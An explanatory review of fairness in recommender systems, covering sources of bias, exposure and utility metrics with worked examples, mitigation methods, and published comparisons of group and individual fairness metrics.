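# Algorithmic bias in recommender systems: how well fairness metrics, mitigation methods and social costs have been tested

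## How recommender systems become biased, and the questions surveys left open

A recommender system is software that predicts which items will suit a user and shows the best-scoring ones as a ranked list. The items can be films, songs, products, restaurants, job vacancies or other people. Shops, streaming services, news sites, social networks and job boards use these systems because their catalogues hold far more than anyone could look through. The list is short, typically one to twenty items according to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen (Rampisela, 2025). Users do not see the items that rank too low to make the list.

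A recommender system is biased when it systematically recommends some items less often than others that would suit users equally well, or gives some users worse recommendations than others. The harm may be slight on a film site, but on a job site bias can keep someone from getting an interview. The EU AI Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses of AI.

### From past behaviour to a ranked list

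When a bookkeeper looks at a dozen vacancies on a job site and applies for two, the site stores each action. Researchers call her clicks and applications implicit feedback because they only hint at what she wants. A star rating would be explicit feedback.

A model uses this record to predict the relevance of every vacancy, meaning how well it would suit her. A very common technique, collaborative filtering, uses the behaviour of other people, because users who acted alike in the past will probably like the same things. One version, matrix factorisation, represents each user and each vacancy as a short row of numbers. The model multiplies her row by a vacancy's row, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get her predicted score for that vacancy. Training adjusts the rows until the scores match the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. The same calculation then gives scores for vacancies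 she has never opened.

Suppose a job site's model scores a payroll clerk's post 0.75 and a finance manager's post 0.74 for a jobseeker. The site sorts all vacancies by score and shows her the top ten. The clerk's post is tenth and the manager's is eleventh, so she doesn't see the manager's post. The site records her clicks, retrains the model on that record, and uses the retrained model to produce the next list. A site like this may also run a recommender that ranks jobseekers for recruiters, in which case the people are the items.

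### Where bias enters

The most obvious source of bias is the stored data. Women trained as bookkeepers may have gone into clerical posts for decades, through discrimination or custom, and a model fitted to their clicks will reproduce that pattern. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, add that earlier versions of the recommender shaped part of the data, since people mostly click on what a site shows them. Removing gender from the data does not solve this, because a postcode or work history can stand in for it. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, note that researchers have largely given up the idea that a system is fair if it ignores protected characteristics.

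The model itself can also introduce bias. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) cites a theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues that matrix factorisation scores popular items above unpopular ones even when users like both equally. An operator may also introduce bias deliberately, for example by favouring the job vacancies that earn it the most money.

Ranking then magnifies small differences. People look at the top of a list far more than at the bottom, which researchers call position bias. The payroll post and the manager's post differ by a hundredth of a point in predicted relevance, which is probably less than the model's error, yet only one has a chance of being clicked.

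The last source of bias is how people respond to the list. Deldjoo and colleagues describe a job recommendation experiment by Sühr and colleagues in which fairer rankings of candidates helped, except where employers had strong gender preferences. The system is later retrained on such responses. If the bookkeeper clicks on the payroll post, the gap of 0.01 can widen, even though she never turned down the manager's post. Wang and colleagues count this feedback loop among the features that distinguish recommendation from classification, the focus of most fairness research in machine learning.

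### Statistical bias and unfairness to people

In this literature, "bias" often has a purely statistical meaning, either a difference between what the model has learned and the world or a skew in what it recommends. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from unfairness, which is a judgement about how the system ought to treat people. A system that recommends popular films too often has a statistical bias, known as popularity bias, but that alone doesn't show that it treats anyone unfairly. Deldjoo and colleagues point out that some items are unpopular because they are bad.

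Deldjoo and colleagues make a similar objection to work that treats frequent and infrequent users as groups. A recommender serves frequent users better because it has more data about them, and it would be odd to call a system unfair when it makes the best use of the data available. The objection is strong for people who simply use a site less, but weaker, as they acknowledge, for groups that had fewer opportunities to use it. Wang and colleagues cite findings that film and music recommenders are less accurate for women and older users than for others. For such groups, the lack of data may be part of the injustice rather than an excuse for it.

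Item-side fairness is largely about who receives attention, and attention depends on position, so measuring that kind of fairness requires some assumption about position bias. Wang and colleagues place position bias among the biases that have little to do with fairness. That is right if position bias is considered only as a habit of readers, but its relationship to fairness is more complicated than the surveys suggest.

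### Who is owed fairness, and how to measure it

User-side fairness concerns the people who receive recommendations. Item-side fairness concerns the items and those who provide them: sellers, musicians, employers, or jobseekers in a recruiter's list. Both can apply to groups, such as women and men, or to individuals, with the rule that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. On the job site the four combinations look like this:

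| | Groups | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| User side | Women's lists suit them as well as men's lists suit men | Two jobseekers with the same training and interests get equally good lists |
| Item side | Women and men with equal qualifications appear equally high in recruiters' lists | Two equally suitable candidates get equal attention |

Definitions of fairness can conflict. A rule that reserves places for a group, for example, may pass over a better-qualified person outside it. Individual fairness also needs a definition of "similar", on which researchers have not agreed, and Deldjoo and colleagues consider this one reason group fairness dominates. The surveys disagree about whether improving fairness for items prevents improving it for users. Wang and colleagues state that when item-side fairness improves, user-side fairness must worsen or stay the same, but Deldjoo and colleagues cite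 a method by Naghiaei and colleagues that improved both without reducing recommendation quality. The trade-off therefore does not hold in every case, and depends on the system and the definitions of fairness used.

The central quantity in item-side fairness is exposure, the attention an item or group can expect from how often and how high the system ranks it. A common convention gives place *i* in the list a weight of 1/log₂(*i* + 1), so the first four places have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. If a recruiter's list shows two men first and then two equally qualified women, the men's exposure is 1.63 and the women's is 0.93. Dividing the women's exposure by the men's gives an exposure ratio of 0.57, where 1 would be parity. Only one candidate can be first in a list, so many researchers add up exposure over many lists and require the total to be fair.

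For the user side the usual starting point is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a score from 0 to 1 for how close a list comes to the ideal order of relevance. It uses the same weights:

DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1), and NDCG = DCG of the list / DCG of the ideal order,

where relᵢ is the relevance of the item in place *i*. Suppose two vacancies suit the bookkeeper and the site puts them in second and fifth place. The DCG is 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. With both at the top it would have been 1.63, so the NDCG is 0.62. The average NDCG of women minus that of men is one version of the utility gap, the difference in recommendation quality between two groups of users. Authors have published both the exposure ratio and the utility gap under the name "demographic parity", which does not help anyone who wants to compare results.

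The job site may still be unfair even if its utility gap is zero. If women in the data mostly clicked on clerical posts, a system that shows them clerical posts scores well on NDCG. It may be equally accurate for women and men while steering them towards jobs with different wages. Vassøy and Langseth therefore distinguish metrics that compare the quality of recommendations between groups from metrics that compare the recommendations themselves, regardless of quality. The two kinds can conflict, and the choice between them depends on whether past behaviour counts as a true record of what people want.

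### Testing a system and changing it

Most research relies on offline evaluation. Researchers take stored behaviour, train the model on one part, hide the rest and check whether the model's recommendations include what users chose in the hidden part. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat on several datasets. But a vacancy that the bookkeeper never saw has no click, so the test will usually count it as irrelevant. Offline evaluation also cannot show what people would have done with a different list.

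Researchers need human participants for that. In a user study, a few participants try out a prototype. In a live experiment, or A/B test, an operator gives randomly chosen users different versions of a working system. Deldjoo and colleagues cite an example from the professional network LinkedIn, where Geyik and colleagues (2019) gave a random half of the recruiters on its hiring platform a ranking that kept the genders represented.

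A mitigation method, meaning a change that is supposed to reduce unfairness, can act at three points:

- Before training, it alters the data. Designers can balance the numbers of women and men in the sample, or add invented users whose ratings shift the predictions for real ones.
- During training, it alters the model's goal. Ordinary training minimises a prediction error *E*. A fairness-aware version may minimise *E* + λ*U*, where *U* is a measure of unfairness such as the utility gap and λ sets how heavily it weighs. Another approach trains a second model to guess a user's gender from her row of numbers, and adjusts the rows until the guesses fail.
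- After training, it reorders the finished list, for example by moving candidates from an underexposed group upwards.

Reordering is the easiest to add to an existing system because it leaves the model unchanged. Changes to the data have received the least attention in work on user-side fairness. Vassøy and Langseth found only three papers that proposed such a method and also tested its fairness. Improving fairness at any of the three points may reduce accuracy, and Rampisela notes that designers therefore usually seek an acceptable balance rather than the greatest possible fairness.

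### What the surveys found missing

The surveys by Wang, Deldjoo, Vassøy and their co-authors appeared in 2022 and 2023. Their counts are a baseline, and later work has addressed some of what they missed. The three main gaps concern how fairness metrics compare, how mitigation methods compare, and what the social costs are.

Researchers had proposed fairness metrics faster than they examined them. Vassøy and Langseth reviewed 47 studies that propose methods for user-side fairness. Even after they merged similar formulas, their tables list thirty metrics, more than half of which appear in only one study each. They saw heavy overlap in what these metrics capture and called for a rigorous analysis that would let the field drop the weaker ones. Two years later, Rampisela still found a lack of studies that analyze the metrics mathematically or compare them in experiments. Without such work, scores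 can be hard to interpret. If a metric gives 0 for perfect fairness and nobody knows its upper limit, a score of 50 could be moderately unfair or almost ideal.

Deldjoo and colleagues trace the difficulty to an earlier step, the choice of a fairness definition. In the more than 160 publications they reviewed, researchers usually assumed a definition, often a target share of recommendations for each group, and then designed an algorithm to reach it. Few discussed why that target would be fair in the particular application. The choice of data made this worse. More than a third of the papers used one of the MovieLens datasets, collections of film ratings, some of which contain no information on gender, age or any other sensitive attribute. A better mathematical understanding of metrics would not solve this problem, because someone still has to define and justify a fair share of job recommendations,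 for example.

Mitigation methods had the same history. Researchers typically showed that their method improved on an ordinary recommender, but much less often tested it against other methods with the same aim. Vassøy and Langseth blame this partly on inconsistent terminology, which led researchers to overlook one another's work, and partly on the lack of standard test data. Of the 47 studies they reviewed, 27 used MovieLens. Four others used reviews from Google's local business listings, so their results could not be compared directly with those of the majority. Deldjoo and colleagues found that most technical papers came with neither code nor data. Vassøy and Langseth did find that comparisons between methods were becoming more common when they wrote.

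The surveys had the least evidence on social costs. Of the 83 technical papers whose experiments Deldjoo and colleagues classified, six involved human participants and three reported field tests. Only 16 works in their whole review accounted for systems that change over time. Clarice Wang and colleagues (2022) developed a method that made career recommendations fairer with no loss of accuracy, but participants in their user study preferred the original recommendations. A better offline fairness score is therefore poor evidence of a benefit that users would recognise. The participants' preference does not show that the original recommendations were fair, though, since people may well prefer suggestions that match a stereotype they grew up with.

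*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) is a wider review of consequences. It classifies 144 articles from several disciplines, covering social media, online retail, urban services such as navigation and ride-hailing, and generative AI. Recruitment is not one of the four areas. Of the survey's nine outcomes, volume (which includes what users spend and what sellers sell) and inequality (the uneven distribution of resources or opportunities) are close to costs. The others are patterns such as polarisation, filter bubbles and loss of diversity, which may do harm but are not measures of it in money, work or health. Pappalardo and colleagues call the existing knowledge fragmentary and the findings often inconsistent.

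Pappalardo and colleagues also explain why better evidence is hard to get. Platforms own the data, routinely run controlled experiments on their own users and restrict outsiders' access to the results. Outsiders who observe behaviour struggle to separate the recommender's effect from everything else that influences a choice. They can also run simulations, but the results depend on the assumptions. Even a live experiment is flawed when users affect one another. If half of the jobseekers on a site receive better recommendations and apply for more jobs, the other half face more competition for those jobs. The difference between the two halves then overstates what everyone would gain if the whole site changed.

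## Metrics for groups of sellers and creators, compared on the same rankings

The exposure ratio is one of about a dozen formulas proposed for checking whether a ranking treats groups of sellers, authors or jobseekers fairly. Most were first tested on separate datasets, some from college rankings and university admissions, so nobody knew whether two formulas would give the same answer about the same system. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) rewrote the main ones in a common notation and ran them on the same search and recommendation data. Their conference version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), added tests of how much the scores depend on settings that researchers must choose. The comparison includes search engines because these metrics need only a ranked list, whether it was produced from a user's history or a typed query.

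### Position weights

Nearly all of these metrics use position weights, and Raj and Ekstrand describe four ways of choosing them:

- Logarithmic weights, 1/log₂ max(*i*, 2) for place *i*, fall slowly. The first four are 1, 1, 0.63 and 0.5. (The convention used for NDCG above starts falling one place earlier.)
- Geometric weights, γ(1 − γ)ⁱ⁻¹, describe a reader who stops after each item with probability γ. If γ is 0.5, the first four are 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06.
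- Rank-biased precision has the same shape, but its parameter is the reader's patience, the chance of going on to the next item.
- The cascade model adds that a reader may stop on finding something relevant, so a good item lowers the weight of everything below it.

The models differ most in the weight they give to places far down the list. In a list of 100, logarithmic weights assign more attention to the last eight places combined than to the first place, but hardly anyone reads search results that way.

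### Six scores for one list

Suppose a shop's list shows two items from seller group A and then two from group B: A1, A2, B1, B2. Each A item has a relevance of 1 and each B item 0.5. With logarithmic weights, the exposure *E* is 2 for A and 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13 for B. The total relevance *R* is 2 for A and 1 for B. Six metrics give this list the following scores:

| Metric | Formula | Score | Perfect fairness |
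|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratio | *E*(B) / *E*(A) | 0.57 | 1 |
| Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) | Distance between B's share of exposure and a target share | 0.14 if the target is one half | 0 |
| Exposed utility ratio (EUR) | [*E*(B) / *R*(B)] / [*E*(A) / *R*(A)] | 1.13 | 1 |
| Realised utility ratio (RUR) | [*C*(B) / *R*(B)] / [*C*(A) / *R*(A)], where *C* adds up weight × relevance | 0.57 | 1 |
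| Inequity of amortised attention (IAA) | Sum over groups of the distance between share of exposure and share of predicted relevance | 0.06 | 0 |
| Expected exposure loss (EEL) | Sum over groups of (*E* − *E*\*)², where *E*\* is exposure under an ideal policy | 0 | 0 |

The exposure ratio and AWRF don't account for relevance. Both are based on statistical parity, which means that a group should receive its share of attention however relevant its items are. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) introduced the exposure ratio, with equal exposure as the target. AWRF, which Sapiezynski and colleagues proposed a year later, leaves the target open, so it could be one half, group B's share of all sellers, or another value that suits the application. Group B has 36% of the exposure here, and whether that is too little or too much depends on the target.

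EUR and RUR also come from Singh and Joachims. EUR measures whether exposure is proportional to merit. Group B supplies a third of the relevance and gets slightly more than a third of the exposure, so the list slightly favors B by this measure. RUR replaces exposure with exposure multiplied by relevance, which is roughly the number of clicks a group can expect. It compares the share of each group's relevance that reaches the reader, which is all of it for A and 57% for B. When the items within each group are equally relevant, as they are here, relevance cancels out of the formula and RUR compares only average exposure per item, even though it is meant to account for merit.

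IAA, which Biega and colleagues (2018) designed for single items and Raj and Ekstrand apply to groups, also rests on the idea of proportional attention. It adds up the gaps for all groups, so the score doesn't show which groups gain. It also relies on the relevance that the system itself predicts. This helps when nobody has judged the items, but a system that underrates group B will get a good score for giving B little exposure.

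EEL, by Diaz and colleagues (2020), starts from an ideal policy that sorts items by relevance and shuffles those that tie. In this example the ideal policy always puts both A items above both B items, so the groups already have their ideal exposure and the loss is 0. If all four items had a relevance of 1, the ideal policy would shuffle them all and the same list would score 0.38. EEL therefore treats equal exposure for equal relevance as ideal, but it also allows a tiny difference in relevance to produce a large difference in exposure. For example, the ideal policy would always put the bookkeeper's payroll post above the finance manager's post because its relevance is 0.01 higher.

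The same list is therefore unfair to B, slightly generous to B, or perfectly fair, depending on which of the six metrics is used. The result for a single metric can also change with the assumption about how soon readers stop. With geometric weights, where γ is the probability that a reader stops after each item, B's exposure is (1 − γ)² times A's, and EUR is 2(1 − γ)². If γ is 0.1, EUR is 1.62, and B gets 62% more exposure than its relevance merits. If γ is 0.5, EUR is 0.5, and B gets half the exposure its relevance merits.

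### What happened on real systems

For recommendations, Raj and Ekstrand used data from GoodReads, a site where readers rate books. They trained four collaborative filtering algorithms, produced recommendation lists for 5,000 users and hid five books per user to serve as the relevant items. The groups were male and female authors. Of 2.4 million books, about 191,000 had a known female author. For search, they used systems that research teams had submitted to the Fair Ranking Track of TREC, a series of shared search experiments. These systems ranked scholarly articles, and the groups were based on the economic development of the authors' countries. The preprint covers three TREC tasks with 14, 23 and 5 systems.

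In each experiment, they ordered the systems from fairest to least fair by every metric and compared the orders with Kendall's τ. This correlation is 1 if two metrics order every pair of systems the same way and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

The metrics did not agree overall, and those that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in the next. In the preprint, the most consistent pair was EEL and the version of AWRF that targets equal exposure, whose correlation was positive in all four experiments and comparatively high in three. In the conference version, which covered GoodReads and the two search tasks from 2020, Raj and Ekstrand report that the most consistent pair was instead AWRF and FAIR. FAIR, a metric by Zehlike and colleagues, checks at each position whether the list up to that point has too few items from the protected group.

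Some of the instability may be due to small numbers. Four book recommenders form only six pairs, so if two metrics disagree on one more pair, τ drops by 0.33. The task with 23 systems has 253 pairs and is much better evidence. The experiments show that the metrics differ, but because no sellers, authors or readers took part in any of them, they don't show which metric comes closest to what those people would call fair.

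The sensitivity analysis in the conference version varied the settings one at a time. List length made no difference on the search tasks, but it affected the ratio metrics and FAIR on the book data. When Raj and Ekstrand changed the weighting model, EEL and RUR changed most. Almost every metric was sensitive to the stopping probability, RUR extremely so, and RUR was also highly sensitive to the patience parameter.

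They recommend AWRF for single lists. For parity over many lists, they prefer expected exposure disparity, the sum of the groups' squared exposures, which is smallest when all groups have equal exposure. Where exposure should follow relevance, they recommend EEL, or IAA if few relevance judgements exist. EEL is a little awkward as a choice because it depended so much on the weighting model. But unlike the ratios, it can handle more than two groups and items that belong partly to several, such as an article with authors from rich and poor countries.

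### Missing labels and empty groups

Raj and Ekstrand gave up on including prefix fairness, a family of metrics by Yang and Stoyanovich (2017), in their comparison. These metrics compare a group's share of the first 10, 20, 30 and so on items with its share of the whole list. If fewer than ten items in a list have a known group, the formula returns a perfect score. Scaling the result also requires finding the most unfair order possible, and the simple method of putting all protected items last fails when some labels are missing.

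The other metrics need workarounds for missing labels. For GoodReads, Raj and Ekstrand treated book authors whose gender was unknown as a third group when they computed IAA and EEL. Guessing the missing labels can be worse than leaving them out. Ghazimatin and colleagues (2022) give an example with four job applicants in which both women rank below both men. If a model mislabels one man and one woman, the two genders appear evenly spread through the list, and the ranking scores as fair on a parity metric. Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021) suggest the safer approach of paying human annotators to label a carefully selected sample of items and estimating the metric from that sample.

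The ratio metrics also have a problem with empty groups. If the list contains no items from the group in the denominator, the exposure ratio and EUR become infinite. If a group has no relevant items, EUR and RUR may be undefined. With five hidden books per user, this can easily happen because all five may be by men. RUR is the most fragile because the list must contain at least one relevant item from the dominant group. For the conference version, Raj and Ekstrand replaced the ratios with smoothed logarithms.

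Missing relevance data affect EUR, RUR and EEL even when every group has some relevant items, because unjudged items usually count as irrelevant, as in other offline tests. If readers have had fewer chances to discover books by women, those books will more often lack ratings, and a merit-based metric will then score their low exposure as fair.

### A proof that some metrics agree

Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, reached a more reassuring result mathematically. They considered only statistical parity for one protected group, and sorted the metrics into three kinds. Top-*k* metrics, which include prefix fairness, compare the group's share of the first *k* places with its share of the whole list. Exposure metrics compare weighted attention. Pairwise metrics use *w*, the proportion of pairs with one item from each group in which the protected item ranks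 higher. The pairwise score is |1 − 2*w*|, which is 0 at parity and 1 when the same group ranks higher in every pair.

The proof assumes that a favoured group's chance of holding a place is highest at the top of the list and never rises further down, and that the reverse is true for a disfavoured group. Under this assumption, three of the top-*k* metrics, the exposure metric and the pairwise metric are all zero when the group's share of the top places equals its share of the whole list, and positive otherwise. Kuhlman and colleagues also prove that the top-*k* and exposure metrics rise and fall together as a group's advantage changes. A system that is fair by one of these metrics is therefore fair by the others. A fourth top-*k* metric, skew, is an exception because it goes below zero when the protected group is underrepresented.

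The metrics give fair rankings the same score but differ on how they score unfair ones. In simulated rankings where the protected group made up 20% of the candidates and was always placed below everyone else, the pairwise metric gave the maximum score of 1. The exposure metric and two of the top-*k* metrics gave only about 0.5 on the same 0-to-1 scale. An auditor who used one of those three metrics and flagged rankings scoring 0.6 or more would miss a ranking that put every woman below every man, if women were 20% of the candidates. Kuhlman and colleagues therefore recommend the pairwise metric for audits, especially when the protected group is a small minority.

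The guarantee also fails without the steady pattern. In a list with the order A, B, B, A, each group ranks higher in half the pairs, so the pairwise score is a perfect 0. But with the exposure weights that Kuhlman and colleagues use (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4), group A gets 60% of the attention and the exposure score is 0.2. They propose a statistical test for the pattern and tried it on rankings of ten American football quarterbacks by about 90 experts in each of 15 weeks, with the two conferences of the National Football League as the groups. Ten of the 15 weeks passed. This is weak support for the pattern, because the test passes any data that do not depart significantly from it, and small samples pass easily.

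This proof is compatible with the disagreements that Raj and Ekstrand found. Half of their metrics use relevance, which the proof leaves out, and real systems differ in more ways than the size of a single advantage. The two teams also defined the exposure metric differently. Kuhlman and colleagues average exposure over the items in a group, while Raj and Ekstrand add it up. If a recommender gave every book in the GoodReads catalogue equal exposure, the averages for men and women would be equal, but the ratio of totals would be only 0.09 because so few of the books have a known female author.

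### Is disagreement a defect?

It may be right for metrics to disagree, since different uses call for different ones. Raj and Ekstrand write that there is no single fairness goal and that each application needs its own. The four-item list partly supports this. The exposure ratio of 0.57 and the EUR of 1.13 are both correct, and they are more useful together because they show that B gets less attention than A and that its lower relevance more than accounts for the difference. If the relevance data are suspect, perhaps because users used to overlook B's items, the exposure ratio is the better guide. Raj and Ekstrand mention this as a reason to compute parity metrics even when relevance data exist.

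But the reply does not cover metrics that share a goal. EUR, RUR and EEL all relate exposure to relevance, yet they rate the same list as generous, unfair and perfect, so an employment agency that has chosen merit as its standard still doesn't know which to use. On real data, the most consistent pair in the preprint combined a metric that uses relevance with one that ignores it, so the declared goal was a poor guide to which metrics would agree. The stopping probability is a fact about readers, not an idea of fairness, and an operator with click records could estimate it. When a guess about that number reverses the verdict, as it does for EUR in the example, the disagreement is a measurement error.

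It is not yet known how much of the disagreement is of this second kind. Raj and Ekstrand say they do not know which design decisions cause it and propose simulations to find out. In another comparison of group metrics, Schumacher, Lutz and colleagues (2022) also conclude that choosing one for a given scenario is not straightforward, because the inventors had different applications and algorithms in mind. If different uses do need different metrics, practitioners need to know which metric suits which use. The advice so far is mostly about the conditions a metric can handle, such as missing labels or more than two groups, and much less about which metric suits a job board or a bookshop. Without that advice, an operator can pick the metric that makes its results look best. The shop in the example could truthfully report that it gives group B 13% more exposure per unit of relevance than group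 A.

### Equal exposure or exposure according to need

All the exposure metrics assume that sellers want attention and that it is worth the same to each of them. Some recent work still makes this assumption. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) presents a method for adjusting a recommender that, by default, aims to give every provider an equal chance of exposure. Its authors call this equal opportunity, whereas Raj and Ekstrand use that term for exposure in proportion to relevance.

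Two other papers from 2026 reject the assumption. *Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restaurant gains more from being at the top of a list at lunchtime than in the middle of the afternoon. It defines an item's income as its exposure multiplied by what a unit of exposure earns at that moment, and calls a series of rankings fair if each item's total income is proportional to its relevance. By EUR, the list in the four-item example was slightly generous to B. But if a view of a B item earns half as much as a view of an A item, B's income relative to its relevance is 0.57 of A's, which makes the same list clearly unfair to B.

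Li and colleagues built a ranking algorithm for this goal and tested it on standard search data. Those data contain no incomes, so they assigned each document an earnings curve for an unrelated product, taken from the logs of real advertising campaigns or online shops. On one combination of search data and earnings curves, income unfairness was 24.2 when sorting by relevance, 1.34 with the best existing algorithm and 1.21 with theirs. Recommendation quality was about 12% lower than with sorting by relevance. They had adapted all the competing algorithms to aim for fair income too, so the comparison does not measure how unequal incomes become when a system equalises exposure alone. The algorithm also needs the earning power of each view as an input in advance. If an item earns little because buyers see it and decide against it, fair income would require showing it to more people, unless the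 relevance estimate already reflects their lack of interest.

Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, go further and let each provider's needs set the standard. A new brand may mainly want to be seen, while an established one wants sales. Their formula for what provider *g* gains from an item in place *i* is

gain = *pᵢ* × (*vₑ* + *r* × *v_b*),

where *pᵢ* is the chance that the user looks at that place, *r* is the item's relevance, *vₑ* is what a view is worth to the provider and *v_b* what a purchase is worth. Each provider also has an expected gain *y*, and the ranking is fair if total gain divided by *y* is the same for all. Ordinary exposure fairness is a special case in which views are worth 1, purchases are worth 0 and *y* is the average relevance of the provider's items.

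They tested this on reviews of musical instruments, video games, businesses in Alaska and beer. On the instrument data, an existing algorithm aimed at fair exposure scored about 4,000 on the new unfairness metric. It scored 0.29 when they aimed it at fair gains instead, and their own algorithm, EquityRank, scored 0.10, so nearly all of the improvement came from changing the goal. On the beer data, a much simpler rule that serves the worst-off provider first did better than EquityRank. EquityRank was better at matching the kind of gain to what each provider valued. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across the four data sets for EquityRank's stronger version, and no competing method exceeded 0.32.

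These results show how far fair exposure can be from meeting needs if needs vary as much as Tu and colleagues assume. They had no access to real providers' data, so they drew the value of views, the value of purchases and the expected gains at random from bell curves. Neither team asked any sellers what they wanted or measured what recommendations earned them. Tu and colleagues also don't specify how to set the expected gain, which they think the platform and its providers should negotiate. They say it could, for example, keep the revenue of disadvantaged providers from falling too low, or give merchants who pay higher promotional fees a greater return.

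## Metrics for individual items and users, tested for defects

Group metrics depend on group labels, which are often missing, and they can fail to detect unevenness within a group. If a job site constantly shows one firm run by a woman and never shows ninety-nine others, firms run by women may still get their fair share of exposure as a group. Individual fairness metrics need no group labels because they compare every item with every other item, or every user with every other user.

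Researchers had examined these metrics even less than the group metrics when Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues published *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023), which they believe is the first critical comparison of fairness metrics for individual items. The team later extended this work to metrics that include relevance and to metrics for users. Rampisela's thesis collects six of the papers, which together cover more than 29 metrics.

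### How to test a metric

This field had no standard checklist for testing fairness metrics, so Rampisela adapted criteria from work on search engines, computer networks and income inequality. The first tests examine a metric's formula to find the range of scores it allows, whether the fairest and unfairest possible recommendations receive the scores at the two ends of that range, and whether some inputs produce no score. Experiments on real and synthetic data then show how the scores are spread in practice, whether they change when the recommendations change, and whether two metrics always rank systems in the same order, which would make one redundant.

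The last test is whether a metric measures what it is named for. Most metrics of individual fairness fail this test because they count every difference in treatment as unfair, whether or not the individuals are similar.

The spread of scores matters because people judge a score by where it falls on its scale. Rampisela cites a case in which two metrics, both scaled from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair), scored the same set of systems. One rated the systems almost perfectly fair, with scores between 0 and 0.04, while the other gave scores between 0.6 and 1, which indicate moderate to high unfairness.

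### A best score that no list can reach

Jain's index, which comes from research on computer networks, is one of the metrics in the 2023 comparison. If *x* is the number of lists in which an item appears and *n* is the number of items in the catalogue, the index is

(Σ*x*)² / (*n* × Σ*x*²).

It equals 1 when every item appears equally often.

Suppose a site has ten items and shows two to each of its three users. That makes six slots, so at least four items are never shown. The fairest outcome shows six different items once each. The counts and their squares each sum to 6, so the index is 36 / (10 × 6) = 0.6. The least fair outcome shows everyone the same two items, which gives 36 / (10 × 18) = 0.2. The scale nominally runs from 0 to 1, but this site can only score between 0.2 and 0.6. Someone who didn't know this could see a score of 0.6 and look for improvements that are impossible.

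The repair is to rescale the score so that the worst and best attainable outcomes become 0 and 1:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst).

If the three lists are A and B, A and C, and D and E, then A appears twice and B, C, D and E appear once each. The index is 36 / (10 × 8) = 0.45, and the rescaled score is (0.45 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.63. This puts the site a little under two thirds of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best.

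The same three lists bring out most of the other defects that Rampisela and colleagues found:

| Metric | What it measures | Original score | Worst and best attainable | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | Evenness of appearances | 0.45 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Coverage (also "qualification fairness") | Share of items that appear at least once | 0.50 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | How evenly the slots are spread over items | Undefined | 0.30 and 0.78, once repaired | 0.79 |
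| Gini index (lower is fairer) | Inequality of appearances | 0.57 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Fraction of satisfied items | Share of items that appear at least as often as an equal split, rounded down, would allow | 1 | Always 1 | 1 |

Entropy has no score because its formula takes the logarithm of each item's share of the slots, and five items have a share of zero. Rampisela solves this by summing over only the items that appear. This is the usual convention in information theory, so the defect is in how recommender researchers wrote the formula, not in entropy itself. In the team's experiments, the original formula failed for every recommender on every dataset.

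Coverage doesn't measure how often each item appears. If the three users saw four different items between them, coverage would be 0.4 whether one item appeared three times or two items appeared twice. Jain's index would be 0.30 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The team suggests using Jain's index instead of coverage when repetition matters.

The fraction of satisfied items has a more serious problem, because its score is perfect whenever there are fewer slots than items, even if everyone gets the same list. If six slots are split equally among ten items, each item's share is 0.6 of a slot, which rounds down to zero, so an item that nobody sees counts as satisfied. Rampisela thinks this cannot be fixed, because any change to the rule would produce a different metric.

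Another metric, violation of coverage disparity, compares how often items appear, but only for pairs that the software treats as similar. For example, one user sees A and B, and another sees A and C. If the software treats A and B as the similar pair, the strictest version of the metric gives an unfairness of 0.5, because A appears twice as often as B. If it treats B and C as the similar pair, the unfairness is 0. Two systems that represent items differently can therefore get different scores for identical lists.

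### The same metrics on real data

The team then ran the original and repaired metrics on seven recommenders and six datasets, which covered music from Last.fm, films from MovieLens, books, and three kinds of Amazon products. The Last.fm data contain 1,859 users and 2,823 items. Ten slots per user gives more than six slots for every item, so the end scores are nearly attainable. The fairest recommender had a Jain's index of 0.134 before rescaling and 0.132 after. Rampisela acknowledges that the repair changes little for a large catalogue with many users. It matters more where there are few items to choose from, as in insurance.

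A larger problem is that metrics can still disagree after rescaling. The recommender with a Jain's index of 0.13 had a coverage of 0.68 on the same data, and its fraction of satisfied items was 0.23, so an operator could call it very unfair or fairly good, depending on the metric. An experiment with invented data shows why. It started with 1,000 users who all saw the same ten items, out of 10,000, and replaced these step by step with items that nobody else saw. When nine of the ten slots held such items, coverage was about 0.9, but Jain's index was still about 0.01. The index squares each item's number of appearances, so the one item that everyone still saw outweighed the 9,000 others. Both scores are valid, but coverage suits an operator who wants every seller to appear somewhere, while Jain's index suits one who is worried about a single dominant product.

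The metrics agreed much more on the order of the systems than on how fair they were. Kendall's correlations between the metrics ranged from 0.81 to 1 on MovieLens and from 0.71 to 1 on Last.fm, except for Last.fm correlations involving the metric violation of coverage disparity. The group metrics that Raj and Ekstrand compared showed no such agreement. One likely reason is that most of the individual metrics start from the same counts of appearances, whereas the group metrics also differ in their targets and in whether they use relevance.

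Two metrics were poor even at ranking recommenders or telling them apart. Both compare each item's exposure with its expected exposure in a random ranking. One, individual-user-to-individual-item disparity, gave all seven recommenders the same score on Last.fm, 0.00097, because with a single list per user the score depends only on the numbers of users, items and slots. The other adds up each item's exposure over all users before comparing, and its scores differed only in the fourth decimal place or later.

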